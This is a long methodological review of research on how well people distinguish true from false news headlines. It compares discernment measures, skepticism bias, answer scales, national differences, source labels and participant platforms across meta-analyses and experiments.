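The AUC needs no such correction, but it is just as coarse. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) calculated it for each participant from two true and six false headlines, which make 12 true-false pairs. Each true headline appears in six of those pairs, so changing its rating can move the score by up to 0.5. Averaging over 150 participants removes much of this noise, but the individual scores remain very rough.

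Very obvious fakes cause a different problem, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes for tasks in which people watch for rare signals. When false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall any further, so if people become more cautious, only their hits decrease, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. The same would happen in a headline task if participants rejected every false headline from the start.

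Some researchers choose the AUC over d′ to avoid reducing ratings to yes or no. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* gives this reason and adds that the AUC requires no assumption about the underlying distributions. Levi and colleagues' simulations show that the AUC can still confound bias with sensitivity.

Others calculate more than one measure. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) planned to use d′ but doubted that 40 headlines per person were enough for a reliable estimate, since other researchers had recommended d′ for tasks with 140 or 400 trials. They also worried that coding the 11-point ratings as yes or no would hide how strongly people believed each headline. They therefore also calculated difference scores from the original ratings. On both measures, people who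 had read tips about AI-generated images did better than those who had read general tips or none.

### The case for a simple difference

Guay and colleagues recommend the difference score as the main outcome in tests of remedies. Their standard analysis is a regression on the ratings of individual headlines:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × true + b₂ × treated + b₃ × (true × treated)

"True" is 1 for a true headline and 0 for a false one, and "treated" is 1 for a participant who received the remedy. The coefficient b₃ is the amount by which the remedy widens the gap, in easily understood units such as percentage points or points on the scale. Because each person rates several headlines and each headline gets ratings from many people, Guay and colleagues adjust the standard errors for both kinds of repetition.

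They start from the aim of making people's beliefs as accurate as possible. By that standard, the group that accepts 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones does as well as the group that accepts 35% and 5%. Faced with 10 true and 10 false headlines, the first group wrongly rejects five and wrongly accepts two on average, while the second wrongly rejects 6.5 and wrongly accepts 0.5. Both make seven mistakes. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, the difference between acceptance rates always equals twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. The second group's higher d′ means that it could do better with a more lenient threshold, but at its present threshold it is right no more often than the first.

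The difference score therefore suits questions about results, and d′ or the AUC suits questions about ability. Guay and colleagues also acknowledge that a relative comparison may sometimes be more appropriate than subtraction. Of the headlines the first group accepts, 71% are true, compared with 88% in the second. This difference matters to someone who mainly wants to avoid believing false news.

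The defence is weaker for rating scales, because the number of mistakes no longer determines the size of the difference. Higham and colleagues treat frequent use of 1 and 7 as just a habit, but it may also express confidence. If so, people who give these answers hold accurate beliefs about most headlines more strongly, and their larger difference score is partly deserved. Average ratings alone don't show whether someone is confident or just prefers the ends of the scale.

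In many datasets the choice of measure makes little difference. In *BRAND*, a database that includes a memory test for brands and their logos, hits minus false alarms and d′ correlated at 0.98 for brands and 0.97 for logos. But two measures that correlate highly across many items can still disagree about a particular comparison, especially if a treatment has made people more cautious.

### The pooled gap and comparisons between groups

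Pfänder and Altay used differences between averages out of necessity, and their main findings held when they switched to d′ and c for the studies with raw data. They accept that the difference score is biased, and cite Higham and colleagues for this in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, the plan for their next meta-analysis. Their new model has the same structure as Guay and colleagues' regression, but it predicts the chance of a "true" answer on the z scale, so the coefficient corresponding to b₃ measures the change in d′. It also estimates all the participants in an experiment together, so they don't have to correct each person's perfect scores. It still assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide.

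The criticism gives no reason to doubt that the pooled gap exists. If true and false headlines seemed equally true to people, the two curves would coincide. Each boundary would have equal shares of both kinds above it, and the difference would be zero however people used the scale. Rating habits can widen or narrow a gap, but they can't create one as long as people apply the same boundaries to both kinds of headline. Since nearly all the estimates are positive, people in these studies do rate true headlines higher.

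The size of the gap is less reliable, but standardising it removes most of the distortion in Higham and colleagues' example. People who mostly answer 1 or 7 have a larger difference between their averages, but their ratings are also more spread out. Dividing the example's differences of 0.997, 1.184 and 2.180 by the standard deviation of single ratings gives a Cohen's d of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.94. Dividing by the standard deviation of participants' averages also removes most of the distortion if everyone in a study uses the scale in the same way. The pooled figure of 1.12 depends more on which of these two standard deviations is used than on where the boundaries between ratings fall.

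The number of scale points also affects d somewhat. Pfänder and Altay found an average d of 1.28 in studies with a 4-point scale and about 0.91, or 29% less, in those with yes/no answers. In Higham and colleagues' model, with peaks one standard deviation apart, replacing an evenly spread 4-point scale with a yes/no question lowers d from 0.96 to 0.83. This 14% drop is about half of the observed one, and the rest presumably comes from other differences between the studies, such as their headlines.

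Comparisons between groups are much more vulnerable to differences in how people use the scale. Researchers usually make these comparisons on the original scale, as in Guay and colleagues' regression, without the protection of standardising each group's ratings by that group's own spread. If older people use the ends of a 7-point scale more than younger people do, they may appear to have far better discernment even when their ability is the same.

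With yes/no answers the risk is smaller, though it grows as people become more cautious. For a group with a d′ of 1, raising c from 0 to 0.3 reduces the gap only from 38 to 37 percentage points, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the gap to 32 points. An intervention that makes already cautious people more cautious could therefore appear to harm their discernment, or could improve their ability without widening the gap.

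For such comparisons, researchers need the individual answers and should check whether the result holds under a different measure. Pfänder and Altay found a larger gap for American samples, but they used average ratings, so the result may partly reflect how Americans use the scales. Sultan and colleagues estimated d′ and c together from individual answers, so their comparisons of age groups and parties are better supported.

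## Do people doubt true news more than they believe false news?

In Pfänder and Altay's collection, people doubt true news slightly more than they believe false news. The average skepticism bias (the error on true news minus the error on false news) is 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.39. In Sultan and colleagues' American experiments, however, participants made about as many mistakes on true headlines as on false ones.

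The bias is less than a third the size of the discernment gap. If the typical standard deviation is about 0.21, as the pooled figures suggest, a bias of 0.32 standard deviations is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.04 from the unweighted means. In a yes/no task with 10 true and 10 false headlines, people would average less than one more mistake on the true headlines than on the false ones.

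With a bias of 0.07, the mean ratings for true and false news average 0.465 instead of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. Anything that lowers ratings of both true and false news, including the wording of the answers, therefore increases the bias.

### A leaning that depends on the headlines

Of the 303 estimates of skepticism bias, 203 are positive, compared with 298 for discernment, so about a third do not support the idea that people are too skeptical. In the 22 papers for which Pfänder and Altay had the raw answers, 59.06% of participants had a positive skepticism bias, 35.07% a negative one and 5.87% none. People with no leaning would get positive scores by chance about as often as negative ones, so the difference between 59% and 35% indicates a real tendency, though it is far from universal.

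Discernment varies mainly between samples, but 61% of the variance in skepticism bias is within samples. The differences within samples come mostly from repeated surveys and from results split by topic. The same participants can therefore be too skeptical of one set of headlines and too trusting of the next, so it is risky to call a whole population skeptical based on one set.

Publication bias probably did not produce the result. None of the original researchers measured skepticism bias in this way, so they had no reason to hold back studies in which it was small or negative. Egger's test showed larger discernment gaps in the less precise studies, but no such pattern for skepticism bias.

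### Why do the two reviews disagree?

Sultan and colleagues estimate an average response bias of −0.03 (95% credible interval −0.11 to 0.05), where negative values mean a tendency to answer "false". Given an equal mix of true and false headlines, an average participant would answer "true" to about 49% of them (46% to 52% across the interval).

The two reviews define bias differently, but this can't explain the conflict. Participants in Sultan and colleagues' data wrongly rejected 31.49% of the true headlines and wrongly accepted 32.76% of the false ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as Pfänder and Altay do, gives a skepticism bias of −1.3 percentage points, which is practically zero and leans slightly toward credulity. Pfänder and Altay still found skepticism when they calculated the criterion c for the studies with raw data.

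Nationality is also an unlikely cause. Pfänder and Altay compared American samples with all others and found a difference in bias of only 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.19). If Americans were unbiased and everyone else skeptical, the difference would be clearly negative. Sultan and colleagues left out Independents, who may judge news differently from Democrats and Republicans, but neither review tests whether they do.

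Part of the disagreement comes from how participants gave their answers. Sultan and colleagues analysed only yes/no answers, some of them converted from longer scales. In Pfänder and Altay's collection, studies that asked for yes/no answers have an average bias of about 0.22, compared with 0.32 overall. A bias of 0.22 equals 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on whether the standard deviations describe participants' averages or single answers, and converts to very roughly −0.1 to −0.2 on Sultan and colleagues' scale. The end of that range closer to their estimate is just inside their interval, so the two reviews are closer on yes/no answers than their overall results suggest.

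Converting ratings to yes/no answers does not remove the bias altogether. Pfänder and Altay report in slides from 2024 that their results also held after this conversion, using an earlier version of their dataset with 232 estimates. Sultan and colleagues also excluded 7-point scales, but this does not explain the conflict. Studies with those scales show almost no skepticism, so excluding them should raise the average skepticism.

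The remaining explanation for the different averages is the choice of studies. Sultan and colleagues stress that results varied widely around their average of nearly zero, with participants leaning towards "true" in some experiments, towards "false" in others and neither way in the rest. They suspect that the selection of headlines matters, since the false ones come mostly from fact-checkers and the true ones from mainstream outlets. Participants may also become more suspicious if they realise that the study is about misinformation. With so much variation, an average over 31 experiments can easily differ from an average over 195 samples. Three American papers that used real-time sampling even found a credulity bias.

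### Answer scales, pictures and ledes

Skepticism bias varies considerably with the answer scale and with how researchers display the headlines. The averages below come from Pfänder and Altay's comparisons between studies.

| Feature of the study | Average skepticism bias (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 4-point scale | 0.51 |
| Yes/no answers | 0.22 |
| 7-point scale | 0.01 |
| Headline only | 0.23 |
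| Headline and picture | 0.45 |
| Headline, picture and lede | 0.56 |

Ratings and yes/no answers give different results partly because ratings also reflect confidence. Suppose a participant rates every true headline "somewhat accurate" and every false one "not at all accurate" on a 4-point scale. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.67 and 0. The error is 0.33 on true news and 0 on false news, so the skepticism bias is 0.33. But the participant put every headline on the correct side of the scale, so the bias would disappear with yes/no answers. Pfänder and Altay compared the two kinds of study and concluded that the skepticism bias comes partly from outright mistakes and partly from such differences in confidence.

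A 4-point scale also has no neutral answer, so people who don't know must choose a side. If they choose "not very accurate" for 30% of the headlines and are otherwise unbiased, the average rating falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the bias rises to 0.10, or nearly half a standard deviation. On a 7-point scale they could choose the midpoint and show no bias. This fits the contrast between 0.51 and 0.01 well, but the same habit would produce an even larger bias with yes/no answers, where "no" counts as 0. The studies show the opposite, so people may handle uncertainty differently when they can only answer yes or no.

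Unequal labels may also bias ratings, but the mild imbalance in the usual 4-point scale is a poor explanation for the high average on 4-point scales. The lowest label, "not at all accurate", is worded so strongly that people should hesitate to choose it for false headlines, which would reduce the skepticism bias.

A severely unbalanced answer scale can make people look skeptical when they aren't. The Portuguese study that Pfänder and Altay excluded offered the answers "not credible", "somehow credible", "quite credible", "credible" and "very credible". A person who finds every true headline "quite credible" and every false one "not credible" has judged them all correctly. But "quite credible" is the third of five answers and counts as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calculated skepticism bias is 0.5. One of the six estimates from this study was 2.54 standard deviations, eight times the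 pooled average, and its size may be largely due to the labels.

Pictures and ledes are associated with more skepticism but not with a significant difference in discernment. This would fit with their lowering belief in true and false headlines alike. A headline with a picture and a lede looks like a social media post, and people say in surveys that they trust news less on social media. Experiments cited by Pfänder and Altay confirm that the Facebook format reduces belief in news, though by much less than the surveys suggest. Neither the news topic nor naming a source had a significant effect on the skepticism bias.

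These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because Pfänder and Altay tested the answer scale and the display separately, and almost all the comparisons are between different studies. Research groups also tend to reuse their own materials. Pennycook, Rand and their collaborators typically show headlines as Facebook posts and ask whether they are accurate, while van der Linden, Roozenbeek and their collaborators tend to show social media posts or WhatsApp conversations and ask how reliable they are. Differences in results between scales may therefore be partly due to the headlines used. Randomly assigning people to different scales for the same headlines would show how much the scale itself contributes.

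### Why lies produce a truth bias

The skepticism bias is surprising because research on lying has repeatedly found the reverse. In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch, hear or read statements and decide whether each speaker is honest. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents with 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

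This tendency to believe is called truth bias. Levine, a communication researcher, measures it as the share of messages that people judge to be honest, and reports that it has always exceeded 50% in his studies. In his truth-default theory, people passively assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Because most of what people tell each other is true, this assumption usually serves them well.

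Street and Masip, in *The Source of the Truth Bias* (2015), tested whether people tend to believe others because they have too little time to think. The time available did not explain changes in this bias. A fourth experiment supported another explanation, that people believe a statement when it seems internally consistent. A one-line headline gives readers much less to check for consistency than a longer story does, so they may rely more on what they already think about the subject or the media.

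Pfänder and Altay predicted that the presumption of honesty would be weaker for news. Trust in news and journalists is low worldwide, and populist leaders have called accurate reporting "fake news" to discredit it. Seeing a lot of false news can also make people doubt news in general. People are even warier of news on social media, and many experiments present their headlines as if they had appeared there.

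Luo, Hancock and Markowitz (2020), in *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media*, adapted the lie-detection procedure to headlines in two online experiments. Participants often judged headlines to be fake, which the researchers call a deception bias, and were right only about 51% of the time. The second experiment also varied the number of Facebook likes. Many likes made headlines seem more credible, so participants became more accurate on real news and less accurate on fake news.

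An Italian experiment shows how strong the leaning towards "false" can be. In *FAKENEWSLAB*, Ruffo and Semeraro (2022) asked 7,298 volunteers to mark 10 true and 10 false news items as true or false. The volunteers got 14.79 of the 20 right on average, but they rated 60% of the items false. The materials invited suspicion because Ruffo and Semeraro had deliberately chosen little-known true stories, some badly written or used as clickbait, and the website was called Fakenewslab. They also recruited people through their own social media pages and by word of mouth, so the volunteers may not have been typical readers.

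People can also believe false news more than they doubt true news. In an experiment with 271 people, Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, varied the source credibility and amount of social endorsement of Twitter posts. Participants judged 60% of the posts to be real, and were right about 77% of the real news and 57% of the fake news.

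The same subtraction puts these results on one scale. The errors for the Italian experiment can be calculated from its average score and the share of items that people rated false.

| Study | Error on true items | Error on false items | Skepticism bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo (lies) | 39% | 53% | −14 |
| Tang and Millet (news posts) | 23% | 43% | −20 |
| Sultan and colleagues (headlines) | 31% | 33% | −1 |
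| Ruffo and Semeraro (news items) | 36% | 16% | +20 |

Judgments of news range from a credulity bias larger than the average in lie detection to an equally large skepticism bias. On average, people are less credulous when judging headlines than when detecting lies, as Pfänder and Altay expected, but they are not reliably skeptical of news. Some of the difference may also arise because liars can choose a plausible story, while false headlines from fact-checking sites include some that few people would believe.

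### Is there more room to raise belief in true news?

Pfänder and Altay argue that if people err more on true news than on false news (the skepticism bias), there may be more room to improve discernment by increasing belief in true news than by reducing belief in false news. They also point out that people see far more true news than false news, so even if the two errors were equal, doubting true news could make people's beliefs less accurate than believing false news would.

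The first argument is weak on its own. The mean error is 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so true news has only 0.04 more room for improvement on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference almost disappears with a 7-point scale and is absent in Sultan and colleagues' data. Pfänder and Altay themselves call the effect small and say it probably depends on which false news the researchers select.

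Some of the possible increase in belief in true headlines may not be worth pursuing. The calculation treats complete confidence in every true headline as ideal, but someone who has read only one line of an unfamiliar story has good reason to rate it just "somewhat accurate". Counting that caution as an error makes sense for scoring a test, but it doesn't follow that the reader should have been more confident.

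A larger error is also not necessarily easier to correct. People could accept more true headlines by becoming more trusting in general, but they would then accept more false ones too, as they did when Luo and colleagues added likes. In a typical experiment, this would barely improve accuracy. Under signal detection theory, a group with a d′ of 0.93 and a criterion of 0.14 (a moderate leaning towards "false") accepts 62.7% of true headlines and 27.3% of false ones, a skepticism bias of 10 points. If the group lost that leaning without getting better at telling true from false, it would accept 67.9% of true headlines and 32.1% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, its share of correct answers would rise only from 67.7% to 67.9%.

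The result changes if most of the news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, the same shift raises the share of correct answers from 63.2% to 67.9%, because the group gains far more true beliefs than false ones. So the case for encouraging trust depends mainly on how common true news is, and hardly at all on the pooled bias of 0.32. That case also assumes that all mistakes matter equally, but believing one false report about a medical treatment can do more harm than doubting many true reports about minor events.

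Gawronski and colleagues go further than Pfänder and Altay and reject the idea that gullibility is the main cause of inaccurate beliefs. They studied partisan bias, which they define as a lower threshold for accepting news that suits one's politics, and found that people doubted true news from the other side much more than they believed false news from their own. On this view, a remedy should specifically reduce people's doubts about unwelcome facts. General warnings about misinformation could make those doubts worse, while general encouragement to trust the news would also make people readier to believe false stories that suit them.

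Comparing the two kinds of partisan error requires a neutral baseline. If a scale or a display lowers ratings of all headlines, doubt about unwelcome news will look stronger than belief in welcome news, even if politics shifts both by the same amount. Pfänder and Altay recommend that future studies include politically neutral headlines for comparison.

In *A cognitive perspective on trust in science*, Pfänder (2025) argues for promoting accurate information alongside efforts against misinformation. The argument for raising belief in true news does not imply that false news is harmless, and he explicitly rejects that reading. Whether a remedy helps depends on how it changes belief in both kinds of news. Even a group that doubts true news too much can gain from learning to recognise false news, provided it does not become more suspicious of true news.

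## Why does the gap differ so much between studies?

Headline studies find gaps of very different sizes, and the obvious differences between the studies explain little of this variation. By a rough calculation, country, answer scale, topic, headline display and whether a source is named together account for at most about 15% of the variation in Pfänder and Altay's collection of studies. Experiments that change one feature at a time give better evidence, and some of their results contradict the comparisons between studies.

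### How wide is the spread?

In Pfänder and Altay's model, differences between samples account for 92.04% of the variance in the gaps, differences within samples for 7.93%, and sampling error for 0.03%. Counting people instead of ratings would raise sampling error's share to only about 0.5%, so chance differences in who took part explain almost none of the variance.

These percentages don't show how far apart the gaps are. The article gives neither the standard deviation of the true gaps nor a prediction interval, which is the range where the gap in a new study would probably fall. The precision of the average allows a rough estimate, however. Dividing the average of 1.12 by its z-value of 20.79 gives a standard error of 0.054. Because the samples have almost equal weight, this should be close to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples, so:

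standard deviation ≈ 0.054 × √195 ≈ 0.75

About two-thirds of samples would then have a gap between 0.4 and 1.9, and a 95% prediction interval would run from about −0.35 to 2.6. The forest plot, a chart of all 303 estimates, shows an even wider range, from about −0.5 to 4. The lower end of the prediction interval is probably too low, because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve. Such a curve would put about 20 of the 303 estimates below zero, but only five are zero or negative. The real distribution is skewed, with a longer tail toward large gaps than toward small or negative ones.

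The 92% of variance between samples covers more than differences between people. Repeated estimates from one sample usually also share a country, a research team, a question and an answer scale, so the 92% includes differences in these too. The small share of variance within samples therefore doesn't show that the gap depends mainly on who takes part.

Some of the spread may come from how Cohen's d is calculated. If researchers divide by the standard deviation of participants' averages, d rises with the number of headlines per person. In the earlier illustration, if half the headlines were true, d would be 0.7 with 2 headlines per person, the fewest in this collection, and 1.4 with 240, the most.

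### What separates studies with large and small gaps?

Pfänder and Altay tested several study features, which they call moderators, by adding each one to their model separately. The average gap was 0.99 outside the United States and 1.28 in studies with a 4-point scale. The table shows how much the gap differed for each feature.

| Comparison | Difference in d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
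| American samples, against all others | +0.23 | 0.02 to 0.44 |
| Yes/no answers, against a 4-point scale | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.08 |
| 6-point scale, against a 4-point scale | −0.41 | −0.70 to −0.12 |
| Political news, against COVID-19 news | −0.26 | −0.51 to 0.00 |
| Other news, against COVID-19 news | −0.01 | −0.35 to 0.34 |
| Headline and picture, against headline only | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
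| Headline, picture and lede, against headline only | +0.11 | −0.12 to 0.33 |
| Source shown, against source not shown | −0.22 | −0.47 to 0.03 |

These differences are small compared with a standard deviation of 0.75. When two groups of studies of equal size have averages that differ by D, the difference adds D²/4 to the variance, or less if the groups are unequal in size. The American advantage of 0.23 therefore explains at most 0.013 of a total variance of about 0.56, or 2%. The same calculation gives at most about 7% for the answer scale, 3% for the topic, 2% for the source and less than 1% for the display.

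The evidence for some of the differences is also weak. Pfänder and Altay describe the topic differences as not statistically significant, although the P value for political news is 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05. This result deserves little weight in either direction. They planned 11 such comparisons for discernment, including one for political congruence. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would still be 43%. A strict correction for 11 tests lowers the limit to about 0.0045, and none of the differences in the table meets it. The closest is the difference for 6-point scales, with a P value of 0.006.

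Sultan and colleagues found no effect of topic on discrimination ability in their American data. They used GPT-4, a language model, to label each headline as related or unrelated to politics, COVID-19 and general health. Two analyses that used different data and sorted headlines differently thus give little reason to think people are much worse at judging political news.

A feature may affect the gap even if its estimated effect isn't statistically significant. For example, the interval for adding a picture includes both decreases and increases in the gap of more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

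As with skepticism bias, even a clear difference between studies would not be enough to identify its cause. For example, *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, by Arechar, Allen and colleagues, is one of the 67 papers in the meta-analysis. It used a 6-point scale, and all but one of its countries are outside the United States. The smaller gap in studies with 6-point scales may therefore partly reflect a smaller gap outside the United States, or the reverse. A regression that includes all the features might help separate their effects, but only for features that researchers recorded, and only if enough studies combine them in different ways.

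In 31 samples, the same people judged both headlines that suited their politics and headlines that didn't. Differences between studies in country, scale and recruitment therefore could not distort the estimated effect of political congruence on discernment, as they could for the other moderators. This estimate is also more precise, with a 95% confidence interval 0.18 wide, compared with 0.50 for the effect of showing the source.

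### Answer scales and question wording

Researchers have no agreed test of discernment. They usually assemble their own headlines and scales without formally validating them, according to *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the question and scale matter by randomly assigning 2,622 Americans to eight versions of the task that used the same headlines.

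All participants saw the 20 headlines of the MIST. The ten true ones came from legitimate news sources, and the ten false ones were written by GPT-2, an early language model. Five groups used a 7-point scale, each for a different question: how accurate, manipulative, reliable or trustworthy the headline was, or whether it was real or fake. Two groups used 6-point scales, and one group chose between "real" and "fake".

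The researchers scored each answer from 0 (most incorrect) to 1 (most correct) and averaged the scores, so a person who rates true and false headlines alike gets 0.5. The wording made almost no difference. On the 7-point scale, the averages were 0.71 for accuracy, 0.72 for manipulativeness, 0.70 for reliability, 0.72 for trustworthiness and 0.70 for real or fake. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* reports a similar result. Its first experiment, mostly with students, compared a question that asked about "claims" and told people to answer to the best of their knowledge with one that asked about "stories". People separated accurate from inaccurate items equally well with either wording when they judged accuracy, but not when they decided what to share.

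Having people choose between "real" and "fake" raised the average score to 0.81. The supplement to *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* gives averages for the three groups that judged whether headlines were real or fake. The raw gap calculated from those averages was 0.36 with the 6-point scale, 0.39 with the 7-point scale and 0.63 with two options.

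Much of this increase comes from scoring, since a choice between two options ignores how confident people are. Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, and Roozenbeek and colleagues combined the two into a scale from very confident that a headline was false to very confident that it was true. Within each person, the median correlations between this scale and the original ratings were above 0.9. Including the direction of the judgment guarantees much of that correlation, but the result is consistent with moderate ratings expressing moderate confidence.

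Standardising the gap, by dividing it by the standard deviation of participants' averages, does not remove the difference here. The resulting d is just over 2 with either rating scale and about 3.4 with two options. This is probably because some people habitually use the ends of a rating scale and others the middle, which adds to the spread of participants' averages. People can't differ in this way when they have only two options.

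In Pfänder and Altay's comparison, by contrast, studies with yes/no answers had about the same average gap as those with 6-point scales (0.91 and 0.87). If yes/no answers generally raise d as much as they did in this experiment, the studies that use them must have other features that lower it. The experiment had no 4-point scale, so it doesn't directly test the finding that yes/no answers produce smaller gaps than 4-point scales. It also used only one set of headlines, which researchers chose because they measured discernment well, so its values of d are much higher than those of most studies.

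### The same headlines in 16 countries

Pfänder and Altay suggest that the gap may be smaller outside the United States because their collection includes many countries of the Global South, where other research has found more belief in misinformation. The difference could also come from the choice of headlines, since researchers usually pick news relevant in their own country. Of the 184 American estimates, 53 come from three papers that sampled fresh news automatically and found smaller gaps than average. Leaving them out would probably increase the difference between the United States and other countries.

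Arechar and colleagues could use the same headlines in all 16 countries because COVID-19 was in the news everywhere. They chose 30 false and 15 true headlines from international sources, such as the World Health Organization's list of COVID-19 myths, and from fact-checkers in several countries. Translators put the headlines into the local languages, and other translators put them back into English as a check. Between February and April 2021, 8,527 social media users each rated the accuracy of about 10 true and 10 false headlines.

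People rated true headlines higher than false ones in every country, but the size of the gap varied widely. The United Kingdom had the largest gap, followed by Brazil, Italy, South Africa, Australia and the United States. India had the smallest, just below Saudi Arabia, China and Nigeria. The United States was above the middle but behind two Global South countries. An average for "all other countries" depends heavily on which countries researchers study.

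The countries differed mainly in how much people believed the false headlines. Indian participants believed them more than twice as much as British participants did, while ratings of true headlines varied comparatively little. The gap tended to be larger in countries with more individualistic cultures, more open political systems and less acceptance of unequal power. But there were only 16 countries, and these characteristics often occur together, so the correlations can't show which of them affects the gap.

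Roozenbeek, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, found smaller national differences in belief in false claims. They asked people in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States, Spain and Mexico to rate six false statements about the virus on a 7-point scale. The averages ranged from 2.31 in the first of two British surveys to 2.78 in Mexico. Country explained only 1.9% of the variance between individuals, so nearly all the variation was among people within the same country. Even so, Britain and Mexico differed by about 0.36 standard deviations, which is enough to matter when comparing national averages. The index contains no true statements, so it measures belief in false claims, not discernment.

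National samples are not fully comparable even when they rate the same headlines. Arechar and colleagues matched each sample to the country's age and sex distribution, but in some countries their participants were much better educated than the population. The headlines were also more familiar in some countries than in others. The researchers doubt that familiarity explains the results, because it usually lowers discernment, yet people in the United States and the United Kingdom did well even though they had probably seen more of the headlines. But people there may also have seen more corrections of the false claims, which would have helped them.

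The gap is a difference between average ratings, so it could also depend on how people in each country tend to use the 6-point scale. Schemer and colleagues avoid this problem in a survey of 19 countries by separating sensitivity from response bias. Arechar and colleagues also averaged the ratings of small groups and calculated how often a true headline scored higher than a false one, which depends only on the order of the average ratings. With ten ratings per headline, the true headline scored higher over 80% of the time in every country, including India. So even where the gap is small, people still tend to rate true headlines higher than false ones.

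### Does naming the source help?

The two meta-analyses had different results on whether showing a headline's source affects the gap. Pfänder and Altay found a slightly smaller gap in studies that named the outlet, but the difference was not significant. Sultan and colleagues found that people told true headlines from false ones better when the task showed a source, by 0.44 on the d′ scale (95% credible interval 0.15 to 0.74). For an average person with no bias towards answering "true" or "false", that is roughly the difference between judging 69% and 76% of headlines correctly. The effect was somewhat larger for Republicans than for Democrats.

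Neither result isolates the effect of the source. Studies that name the source may also use different headlines or recruit different people, and Sultan and colleagues did not adjust for either in this analysis. Their main model allows both discrimination ability and response bias to vary between experiments, but their model of the source's effect allows only response bias to vary, so the interval is probably too narrow. For 44 of the 303 estimates, Pfänder and Altay could not tell from the papers whether participants saw a source.

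Experiments can test the effect of the source by showing the same news with and without it. Aslett, Godel and colleagues did this with news that people judged in real time, and found that information about the source made them better at telling true from false. Pfänder and Altay, however, cite work by Dias, Pennycook and Rand as evidence that showing the source has at most a small effect on accuracy ratings. Sultan and colleagues describe mixed results from studies that varied how prominently the source appeared or which party it favoured.

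These findings are compatible if naming the source helps only when readers learn something from it that they couldn't get from the headline. A story that fact-checkers have rated false may sound so implausible that readers learn nothing more from seeing the name of an obscure website. When a new report could easily be true or false, the outlet's reputation may be the best evidence they have. But readers who rely on reputation will be misled when a trusted outlet makes a mistake or an unfamiliar one is right. The effect of naming the source should therefore vary with the headlines and outlets, and an average across all studies has little meaning.

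### Paid participants on two platforms

Where researchers recruit people seems to matter more than most features of the task. Sultan and colleagues compared experiments on Lucid with those on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Discrimination ability was 0.60 higher on MTurk on the d′ scale (0.52 to 0.68). The real uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because the model does not let discrimination ability vary between experiments. If the two groups are equally far from the overall estimate of 1.19 and neither has a response bias, MTurk participants judge about 77% of headlines correctly and Lucid participants about 67%.

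One possible explanation is that participants pay more attention in some studies than in others. A participant who clicks through the headlines without reading them shows no discernment and lowers the study's average. In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, which used Lucid, people who passed more attention checks discerned better in every country. Passing one standard deviation more of the checks went with a gap about 4 percentage points wider. The researchers had already turned away people who failed either of two very easy checks at the start or had no social media account, which excluded 20,216 of the 54,757 people who began the survey. Two studies on the same platform may therefore have quite different participants if their exclusion rules differ.

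Random clicking is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the platforms. If Lucid participants were otherwise as able as those on MTurk, about 40% of them would have to answer at random, with a d′ of zero, to lower the average d′ from 1.49 to 0.89. Many more people might read carelessly without answering completely at random, but other causes probably contribute. The comparison does not adjust for age, politics or analytical thinking, all of which are related to discernment in the same data.

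MTurk participants may also have had more practice. Sultan and colleagues suggest experience with news-related tasks as a possible reason for the MTurk participants' better results, along with differences in how the platforms maintain participant quality. People who have taken part in several such studies may have learned what false headlines tend to look like. They may also recognise individual headlines, since research groups reuse their materials and often tell participants at the end which ones were true. Recognising headlines would widen the gap in the experiment without making people better at judging news they haven't seen before. Randomly assigning headlines to be old or new could test this explanation, but it would not show how attentive people are on each platform. That would require running the same task on both platforms, with the same entry checks and payment.

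## How much does the choice of headlines decide the result?

The same people can look skeptical or credulous, and good or mediocre at telling true from false, depending on which headlines they see. In three American papers that relied mostly on algorithms or social media data to select headlines, participants discerned less well than the pooled average and erred towards believing too much. Pfänder and Altay therefore limit their conclusion to mainstream true news and fact-checked false news.

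### How a headline gets into an experiment

Researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream outlets. After a pretest, they often drop unsuitable headlines and keep equal numbers of true and false ones, and equal numbers that favour each party. Each of these steps affects how hard the test is.

Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates, and they choose claims partly by whether they can be verified. *The truth game* (2025) studies these choices through 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 debunking articles from eight countries. Claims that can be plainly refuted also make clear-cut test items, so selecting them should widen the gap. But fact-checkers have little reason to refute a story that nobody believes, so they should tend to leave out the most absurd falsehoods, which would narrow the gap.

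Debunked stories also have a published correction, which some participants may have read. Pfänder and Altay can't rule out that people's discernment partly reflects the past work of fact-checkers. The longer after a story's publication the experiment takes place, the more time people have had to learn whether it is true.

Mainstream outlets mostly publish unsurprising news, so a typical true headline is easy to accept. Researchers can make true headlines harder to accept by choosing odd stories. In Ruffo and Semeraro's Italian experiment, most participants got three of the ten little-known true stories wrong.

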